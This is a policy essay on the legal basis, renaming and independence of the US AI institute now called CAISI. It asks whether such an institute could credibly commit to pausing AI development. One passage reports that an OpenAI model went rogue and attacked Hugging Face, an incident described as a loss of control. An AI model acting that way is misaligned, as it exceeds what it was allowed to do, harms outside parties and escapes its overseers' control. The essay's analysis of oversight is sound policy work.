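# How long AI institutes created by executive action last, and whether they can commit to a pause

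## What would it mean for an institute without a statute to promise a pause?

In November 2023 the US Department of Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models. No law established it by name. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the institute and changed its mission. Could an institute that the executive branch can create and change without a statute promise a pause in AI development, and would the affected companies have reason to believe it?

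The institute is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has never had the power to order a pause, and it has never committed itself to calling one. Its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations, guidelines and coordination with other agencies, none of which would let it order a company to stop. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to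 the institute. The question is therefore what a body could promise when a president, minister or department has created it under powers they already hold.

### The ladder of legal foundations

Some public bodies are much harder to get rid of than others. The table ranks five legal foundations from weakest to strongest, in US terms. A minister in a parliamentary system does roughly what a department secretary does in the US.

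| Foundation | Who can abolish the body | Who can redirect it | Who can cut its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secretary's or minister's decision | The same office-holder or a successor, by a new decision | The same people, by the same act | The department, by moving funds; Congress, through appropriations |
| An executive order | The sitting president, by a new order; Congress, by law | The sitting president, by a new order; Congress, by law | Congress, by withholding funds or banning their use |
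| A unit inside a statutory agency | The agency's head or the secretary, by reorganizing | The same people, by internal instruction | The agency, within its budget; Congress, through appropriations |
| A body named in statute | Congress, by repealing the law | Congress, by amending the law; the executive, where the law leaves room | Congress, by appropriating less or nothing |
| A statutory body whose head has protection from dismissal | Congress, by repealing the law | Congress, by amending the law; the president cannot simply replace the head | Congress, by appropriating less or nothing |

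A secretary can make a decision quickly, and it can be replaced just as quickly. Howard Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress to turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The Department of Commerce made the change public in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced "his plans to reform the agency" under the president's direction.

An executive order, a president's written instruction to the executive branch, can outlast the president who signed it. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order stays in force until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it. A sitting president can normally revoke one at once without consulting the other branches. For example, in 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not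 join a union. Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009.

Congress can also undo a president's order. It nullified George H. W. Bush's order directing his health secretary to establish a bank of human fetal tissue. Such repeals are rare because a president who likes the order can veto them. Richards cites one estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

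Revoking an order does not automatically reverse what agencies did under it. Three days after Trump revoked the 2023 order, he signed another, reproduced in CustomsMobile's notes to the US Code. He directed his advisers to look for earlier actions that stood in the way of his new policy, and agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.

A unit can lack a statute of its own but sit inside an agency that has one, with duties that no president can revoke. NIST (2025) traces its AI work partly to executive orders and partly to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress called for NIST's framework for managing AI risks. That law would still stand if every executive order on AI were revoked, but it protects the task and the agency, not the office that does the work. It is therefore arguable whether such a unit is more secure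 than a body created by executive order, since an agency head can dissolve an office with less formality than a president needs to sign an order. The US institute rests on both a department's decision and the statute of the agency that houses it.

Naming an institute in statute limits what a president can do to it by order. Once Congress has written the terms of an order into law, Richards notes, the president can no longer revoke them with a new order and must follow whatever procedure the law lays down. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Trump ordered departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order covers official communications and other non-statutory documents. It therefore doesn't apply to names set by statute, but the institute's name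 was not set that way.

Codifying the institute in statute would not make it permanent, though supporters of legislation sometimes describe it that way. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, used the word for Representative Jay Obernolte's plan to codify the institute. A later Congress can repeal a statute, and a statute can leave the executive a good deal of discretion. For example, under an amended text of H.R. 9363, a bill on the institute that was before the House Science Committee in June 2026, the commerce secretary "may" study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department, if he thinks a study appropriate (House Science Committee, 2026).

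The strongest legal foundation, a commission whose members are protected from removal at will, has recently lost most of that protection in the United States. For ninety years Congress could allow presidents to remove members of certain commissions only "for cause", usually meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by 6 votes to 3, that such protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission violates the Constitution, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had permitted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

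In the Court's view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and whoever exercises executive power must answer to the president. Ordering a company to stop training a model looks like a clear case. So Congress can probably no longer protect the head of a body that could halt development from dismissal, though such a body most needs that protection. A body that only tests and publishes might have a better argument for it, but the justices declined to draw the outer boundary of executive power. They also left open whether a president may directly dismiss lower-ranking officers, and a director working under the head of NIST might be one.

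The Federal Reserve remains an exception because of what the Court called its "distinct historical tradition". Even the Fed's position is not wholly settled. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the justices voted 5 to 4 to let the governor Lisa Cook keep her seat while her case continues in the lower courts. An AI institute founded in 2023 has no comparable history. Congress could still require Senate confirmation of a body's leaders, a quorum before it acts, or a supermajority vote that includes at least one member from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all, which would be a serious drawback for a body that might have to call a pause within days.

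### Permission to exist and money to operate

Congress can cut off a body's funding without abolishing it, whichever of these legal foundations it has, because authority and funding come from separate laws. The Congressional Research Service (2020) defines an authorization as a statutory provision that gives the government authority to act, which may establish an agency or continue an existing one. An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which allows it to enter into financial obligations. Congress is supposed to pass the authorization before the appropriation, but the authorization itself provides no money.

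The institute's funding is separate from its legal status. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although no law establishes it. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Transformer describes, would authorize $100 million, but the institute would receive no additional money until another law appropriated it.

Congress has used its control over spending against bodies that presidents created. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order providing for a Legal Examining Unit in the federal civil service. Richards documents that spending laws from 1997 to 2009 still barred the use of funds to establish it. The order could stay on the books because no money could be spent on the office.

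Under section 1347 of title 31 of the US Code, an agency more than a year old may not pay its expenses from money otherwise available unless Congress has specifically appropriated the money or authorized its use. If a new agency has substantially the same duties as one that a president set up by executive order, its age is counted from the start of the older agency, so renaming an agency does not restart the year. The rule applies to agencies and probably does not cover an office that spends its parent agency's appropriation, which gives a body without a statute a practical advantage in being inside NIST.

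### What "lasting" can mean

People who say an institute "survived" a change of government may mean different things. Formal survival means the body still exists, under whatever name. Mandate continuity means it still has its original task. Operational independence means it can choose its tests, reach findings and publish them without political approval.

For example, a hypothetical Bridge Safety Office could keep its staff and building but start promoting bridge exports and clearing every report with the minister.

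The loss is easy to see in that example, but in real cases observers can disagree, particularly about the mandate. When the AI Safety Institute lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its primary role "more or less the same", since it would still test models and work with industry. MeriTalk stressed that the mission statement had changed along with the name. Both descriptions are accurate. Whether the mandate continued depends on whether "mandate" means the institute's activity (evaluating models) or its purpose in doing it.

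A stronger legal basis protects these three properties unequally. It does most for formal survival, because abolishing a statutory body takes an act of Congress. A statute can also preserve the mandate if it sets out the duties in enough detail. Independence is the hardest to secure by law, because an administration can erode it without any legal act. Former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that by November 2026 the White House had asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices, and that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Some observers thought that closer ties could bring the institute prominence and money. More funding and access to the president might well make it more influential, but it would still need someone's permission to say anything unwelcome.

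Independence is probably the most important property for a pause, because an institute can continue to exist and test models without being free to announce bad results.

### Three promises inside a pause commitment

A pause commitment is a promise that specified kinds of AI development will stop under certain conditions and resume under others. In practice, it requires three promises from parties with very different powers.

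The institute promises to make a pause call, a public declaration that the conditions for stopping have been met. It needs no statutory power over companies to make that statement, but it does need evidence, and it gets access to unreleased models by agreement. In 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that it had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives. If a company withdrew, or a secretary wanted narrower terms, the institute could be left with no basis for a call. Even if it reached a finding, it would still need to be free to publish it.

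The government promises to hold every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, to the pause. This is a promise to coerce companies, and the institute cannot make it on the government's behalf. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House completed in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary. Washington does have some compulsory tools. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but by Transformer's account the institute played only a peripheral part in the decision. Blocking access to two named models is also much narrower than stopping all development of a certain kind at every company because of a published test result.

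Finally, developers promise to stop. Any developer can already halt its own training run without permission, but the promise would oblige it to stop on someone else's judgment, perhaps when its own engineers disagree and a rival is a month behind. Current federal guidance leaves that judgment with the company. In October 2026 the institute and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these advise organizations to start or resume a run only when their own leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment.

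The promises depend on one another. If the institute calls a pause and nobody enforces it, the call is only advice, which a cautious company may follow to its own disadvantage. If the government enforces a pause without an independent call, companies have grounds to suspect that the timing was political. The theory of credible commitment deals with when a developer would have reason to believe any of these promises, and it needs its own treatment.

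Each promise also needs a matching promise about how the pause ends. The institute has to say what evidence would lead it to withdraw the call, and who would examine that evidence. The government has to promise to release all developers on the same terms, and not to keep the restriction for some other purpose once the danger has passed. Developers have to agree not to restart early, and to agree on what counts as restarting, because a company that keeps running small experiments during the pause may return with a lead. Without such terms, a company that stops cannot tell a two-month pause from a permanent ban, and it has a strong reason to fight the call from the first day.

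An institute created by executive action could promise on its website that any call for a pause will lapse after ninety days unless it publishes new test results to support the call. A new director or secretary could then remove that promise. Congress has set firmer exit terms for sanctions against Russia. It codified sanctions that had begun as executive orders and, as Richards describes, specified in the same law how a president may terminate them.

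## What ended, and what survived, when the 2023 executive order was revoked?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because the order had not created it, although people often describe it as a product of the order. But the order did require companies to report their largest training runs to the government, and that requirement had little other legal basis.

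### The order gave NIST tasks but created no institute

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register and does not mention an AI Safety Institute. Biden assigned the testing and standards work to the secretary of commerce, "acting through the Director of" NIST, and set a deadline of 270 days for most of it. NIST had to write guidance on the risks of generative AI and start developing benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws, and help provide facilities for such tests.

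In the 2023 executive order, Biden established a White House AI Council and listed its members by office. He also told the secretary of homeland security to establish an AI Safety and Security Board. He could have set up a testing institute by either method, but he left that to the Commerce Department.

Within two days of the executive order, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in a press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), that it "will establish" the institute through NIST to support the responsibilities Biden had just given the department. Officials later wrote that Commerce had done so at the direction of Biden and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The department had therefore created the institute by its own decision, with the president's backing, so the next president had no founding order to revoke.

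The institute was announced on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. NIST (2023) referred to it the next day as "announced yesterday", though some press accounts date it about a year later, to late 2024. Also on 2 November, NIST gave formal notice of a consortium of outside organizations in the Federal Register notice *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). On 17 November an official welcomed participants to an institute workshop at the Commerce building, and NIST published the remarks.

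Turning the announcement into a working office took longer. In early 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. NIST's bulletin on the appointments, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, uses both "will be established" and "was established" for the institute within a few lines. One could reasonably date the institute from the 2023 announcement or the 2024 appointments. Late 2024 is too late, because the institute had already signed agreements with two leading AI companies by August of that year.

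The confusion may come from two events in the autumn of 2024. Biden issued a national security memorandum that gave the institute a central role in the government's testing of advanced models, and the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes.

### The laws NIST could rely on

A federal office needs legal authority for its work even if no law names it. In August 2024, NIST's director signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), in which Commerce and Energy agreed to work together on testing AI models. The memorandum mentions Biden's order as background, but cites sections 272(b), 272(c), 273 and 278h-1 of title 15 of the US Code as Commerce's authority to sign. Congress had enacted all four provisions, so none depended on the order.

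Sections 272 and 273 of the U.S. Code cover NIST's general functions. Section 278h-1, *Standards for artificial intelligence*, covers AI, and Congress added it through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Its mission begins "The Institute shall", where "the Institute" means NIST, not the AI Safety Institute, which did not exist until nearly three years after the act.

Congress also authorized spending for this work. The U.S. Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2021) lists $77.44 million for fiscal year 2023, $85.18 million for 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025, and lists no amounts for later years. These sums covered all of NIST's AI work, not the institute's own budget.

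In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NIST to continue this work, research AI-enabled cybersecurity and establish testbeds, according to NIST's list of its mandates. A provision of the act in the U.S. Code includes safety and security among the qualities that NIST's AI guidelines should promote. An administration would therefore need Congress to remove safety from NIST's duties, although it can remove the word from an office's name on its own.

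NIST could use these laws to test a model that a company had handed over, but Commerce does not seem to have read them as a power to demand one. In the memorandum with the Energy Department, Commerce took responsibility for negotiating with AI companies for access, which would have been unnecessary if it could require them to provide it.

### What the institute did under Biden

The two departments divided the testing. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear and radiological threats and could run classified tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce would lead the unclassified tests, which covered dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The memorandum was to run for five years, until August 2029, past the end of the next presidential term. But it created no legally binding obligations, committed no money or staff, and let either department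 leave on thirty days' notice. The institute's arrangements with companies were also loose.

The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

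By the first anniversary of Biden's order, the institute had completed one pre-release test of a new advanced model. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) also reports about 280 consortium members and several voluntary guides to managing AI risks. Before the change of president, the US and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

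Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the institute's agreements with the two companies as "non-legally binding". NIST's announcement mentions no right for the institute to delay a release and no duty for a company to act on its feedback. If the institute had found that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could have warned the company, but the company could have released the model the next day without violating any term that NIST had announced. The company would have risked its reputation and its relations with the government, but probably not a penalty under the agreement. The institute also did not publicly promise to test every model or to publish every result.

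### The duty to report large training runs

Biden's order did impose one important requirement on companies, which was to report on certain AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the commerce secretary had to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

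A company had to report the training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how it kept them secure, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Biden set provisional thresholds until Commerce could write its own. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal networking. A cluster at that threshold would need 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because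 real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum.

The U.S. Department of Commerce said that by the order's first anniversary, companies had notified it of their safety test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly.

The reporting duty gave the government information that the voluntary agreements did not guarantee, though it didn't let anyone stop a training run. Officials could learn of a run while a company was still planning it, even if the company had signed no agreement, whereas under the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the institute would see a model shortly before release. Someone deciding whether to call a pause would want to know about planned runs, because training may already be over by the time a model arrives for testing.

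### The revocation, step by step

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile place the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, so it was one item in a very long list. The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions to the departments, including the instruction to require reports from developers, and the text that had established the White House AI Council. It did not change NIST's statutes or the Defense Production Act.

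Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to undo earlier work that stood in the way of his policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order put three White House officials in charge of the review: the advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security. Where agencies could not undo an action at once, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

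Trump named only two documents for revision, both memoranda from the White House budget office to federal agencies, and gave the office 60 days to rewrite them. He did not mention NIST or the institute.

It is debatable whether the review covered the institute. Commerce had announced the institute as a way to carry out its tasks under Biden's order, so the reviewers could fairly have treated it as an action taken under that order. But NIST's own statutes gave Commerce the authority to run such an office even without the order. The review more clearly covered the 2024 national security memorandum, because Biden's order had directed officials to draft it.

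The answer made little practical difference to the institute. The new commerce secretary could have closed it without any review, but he kept it and later renamed it.

Meanwhile, the institute was losing people. Kelly left in February 2025, others also departed, and the remaining staff faced the threat of layoffs. The institute's legal position appeared unchanged. NIST's page on the company agreements, updated on 4 February, still described the institute as part of NIST, with the task of developing tests and guidelines. But an office that evaluates advanced AI models depends on a small number of specialists, and it can lose much of its ability to do the work without any change in its legal position.

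The company agreements survived too, though not on their original terms. In May 2026, a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. The agreements were easier to renegotiate because they imposed no binding obligations. Either side could ask for new terms without a dispute over breach of contract, and a new administration could take over the agreements without having to defend the original terms.

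### Why the duty on companies was the more exposed part

The reporting duty in effect ended with Biden's order, because it depended on officials continuing to require reports, and they no longer had the president's instruction to do so. The institute could continue, with NIST paying its staff, unless someone decided to close it.

Commerce could have made the duty harder to undo by finishing its rule on quarterly reports. To repeal a final rule, a new administration usually has to propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons a court will accept, which can take a year or more. But Commerce had not issued the final rule when Biden left office. A proposed rule binds nobody, so Trump's appointees could leave it unfinished.

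The government also needs more legal authority to compel a company than to invite it. NIST can ask a company for a model under its general functions, but demanding information requires a statute that permits the demand and an official willing to use it. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president. Biden's order delegated the job of demanding information to the commerce secretary, and his successor was able to end that delegation on his own by revoking the order. A later president could order similar reports again for as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

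Finally, the reporting duty was a burden on companies. Trump presented his January order as a way to remove "barriers to American AI innovation", and a compulsory report to the government is much easier to call a barrier than a voluntary testing service, which officials can present as help for American firms.

The legal basis of each measure probably decided what ended automatically when Trump revoked the order. The contrast between the reporting duty and the institute can't establish this, because they also differed in how much they burdened companies. Trump may have removed what companies disliked and kept what they didn't mind. But the White House AI Council imposed nothing on companies, and it still lost its founding text on the same day as the reporting duty, because Biden had established it in the order. The burden on companies may matter more for whether anyone in government later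 tries to bring a measure back.

A government promise to enforce a pause would be more like the reporting duty than the institute, because it would bind companies, and it would burden them far more than reporting did. If it rested on an executive order, each new president would have to choose to keep it. The courts would be little help, since both Biden's order and Trump's state that they create no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If a company stopped training under such an order because the government had promised to hold its rivals to the same terms, and the next president let those rivals go ahead, the company could not use the order to make the government keep its promise.

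## How has the institute changed since it was renamed in June 2025?

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept most of its tasks but changed their purpose. The institute's independence suffered more in 2026, when the White House removed a new director within days and officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

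### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

The table compares the institute's work under Biden with the tasks that the Department of Commerce listed in June 2025.

| Area | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with AI developers | Kept, and extended to companies that evaluate models |
| Testing | Unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
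| Guidance | Voluntary guides to managing AI risks | Kept, with the emphasis on security |
| Work with other agencies | Shared testing with the Energy Department, among others | Kept, with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on the list |
| Stated aim | AI safety | Dropped in favor of innovation and national security |
| International work | Joint tests with Britain and a network of similar institutes | Changed to opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and securing US dominance of AI standards |
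| Foreign AI systems | Not a stated priority | Added: assessing rival countries' models and the adoption of foreign systems |

Most of what the institute had publicly done under Biden stayed on the list. Lutnick also left it inside NIST.

The list of risks did change. In 2024 Commerce had agreed with the Energy Department that its tests would cover loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Lutnick did not include it among his three risks. He gave those only as examples, so CAISI could still test for loss of control, but in 2025 it was harder to demonstrate than a model's skill at hacking.

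That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, an AI tools company. Representative Jay Obernolte called the incident a "loss of control" at a House hearing, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The department's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's guidance had always been voluntary, so it could not limit anyone.

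The new tasks were mostly about foreign countries. Lutnick wanted CAISI to look for security flaws in rivals' AI systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone can trigger later. He also wanted it to assess the state of international competition in AI and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. This last task could make it awkward for CAISI to call for a pause, because it would be telling American companies that they had to stop after arguing that foreign governments' rules for them were unnecessary.

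### A new name or a new purpose?

FedScoop read the June 2025 change as mainly a new name, and the staff's later work supports that reading. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had under Biden. It also still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had once led OpenAI's work on model alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

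Testing seems to have increased. By October 2024, the institute had completed one pre-release test of a new advanced model. In May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, according to the Miami Herald. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one may include tests of models that were already public, but they give no sign that the office had stopped working.

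The other reading is that Lutnick changed the institute's purpose. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes an office that the administration had refocused toward "innovation" over "safety". A change of purpose may make little difference to a routine test, since measuring whether a model can write malicious code takes the same skills whatever the reason for measuring it. It matters more when a test produces a worrying finding about an American model, because an institute meant to promote American innovation has a reason to withhold a finding that a safety institute would have reason to publish.

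Both readings fit the facts, but the change of purpose is more relevant to a pause, because a call for one would be about the most unwelcome finding the institute could publish.

### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the head of CAISI. Four days later the White House removed him. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance.

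Burns held the job for only four days, so his performance can hardly be why he lost it. The White House could plausibly have worried about a conflict of interest, since he would have been testing his former employer's models. But people with the skills to test advanced AI models have often worked at a company that builds them, and excluding everyone who has would leave few candidates. If the White House excluded only people from a company in dispute with the president, that would be a political test.

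About a week later, Chris Fall took over. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had more recently been an adviser at Commerce.

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Interest in testing had grown since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

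Later in May, Commerce removed the section of its website that described the three agreements. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. There is no public sign that any of the companies withdrew from the agreements, but the removal made it harder for outsiders to find out what the companies had agreed to.

### The June order gives the central role to other agencies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the government 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and codebreaking, would decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

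The order also called for a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building would be covered. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that nothing in that section of the order authorized compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasted this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

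In the order, Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer systems. He did not name CAISI, but the agencies had to consult Commerce through the director of NIST. Biden had given the main testing work to Commerce in 2023, so this was a large shift in responsibility, though only for cyber capabilities. The order did not change CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks.

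CAISI was not completely shut out. Transformer reported in July that the institute was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. The NSA may be better placed to judge a model's hacking skills, because it can compare the model's results with secret knowledge of real attacks.

CISA was a less obvious choice. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. These cuts show that an agency can lose much of its capacity under one administration even if Congress established it by law, as it did CISA in 2018.

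### Public reports stop, except on Chinese models

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Other articles repeated the story, including Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* and *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), but both relied on the Journal and so do not independently confirm it.

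CAISI nevertheless published at least two assessments the next month. One, which NIST released on 17 July, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese models with publicly available weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. The study shows that cooperation with Britain survived Lutnick's changes.

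So the halt was partial. The two July reports were about Chinese models, which Lutnick had specifically asked CAISI to assess. American models appeared in the GLM-5.2 evaluation only for comparison, in a chart of the best American and Chinese systems over time. In late 2024, by contrast, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same, especially before the flaws are fixed. But officials could withhold the technical details and still publish the conclusion. If CAISI could not publish conclusions about American models, it could not publicly call for a pause on one either.

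Some members of Congress wanted the public work to continue. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which cites the Journal's story, credits CAISI with a "leading role" in showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones, the part of its publishing that had continued.

### How Commerce restricted Mythos and Fable

Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is the clearest case so far of the US government using a compulsory power to restrict advanced AI models, and the institute seems to have had little influence over it.

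Export controls allow Commerce to require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. This authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the department did not need Anthropic's consent or a new executive order. Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out using the new framework as a basis for compulsory licensing but left the government's existing powers in place.

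Accounts of the restriction differ. Straight Arrow News reported that Commerce had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to the models on national security grounds. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* and Transformer described the models as blocked, and Transformer wrote that one had gone offline. Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones.

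Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer described it as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people the president listened to. They included the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department issued the order, apparently had less influence than the others. Politico named several more officials who took part in the early discussions, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, but it named nobody from CAISI.

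CAISI staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. The following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that he was also behind talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. "Peripheral" fairly describes CAISI's part in the decision to restrict the models, but it may understate Fall's part in ending the restriction.

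The restriction lasted nearly three weeks. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while another White House economic official argued for terms friendlier to industry. Lutnick then lifted the restriction and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's safety concerns.

The episode shows that Washington can restrict a model quickly when senior officials want to. It gives less reason to hope that published tests will decide when a restriction begins and ends. The terms for lifting this one seem to have come out of negotiations, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what it would have to do. A rival watching the dispute might reasonably have concluded that it should spend its money on lobbyists. The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and according to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved there too.

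### Fall leaves, and Congress asks questions

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the participants included Commerce but not CAISI.

On 20 July a Commerce spokesperson confirmed that Fall had resigned after three months. The administration gave no reason. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). If so, his departure is weak evidence of a conflict over policy. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent one, and he still held the role when the Associated Press reported on the institute in November.

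An acting head with another full-time job can keep an office running, but Raman also has to protect the rest of NIST, including its budget and its relations with the commerce secretary. He would have more to lose from an unwelcome announcement than a director responsible only for the institute.

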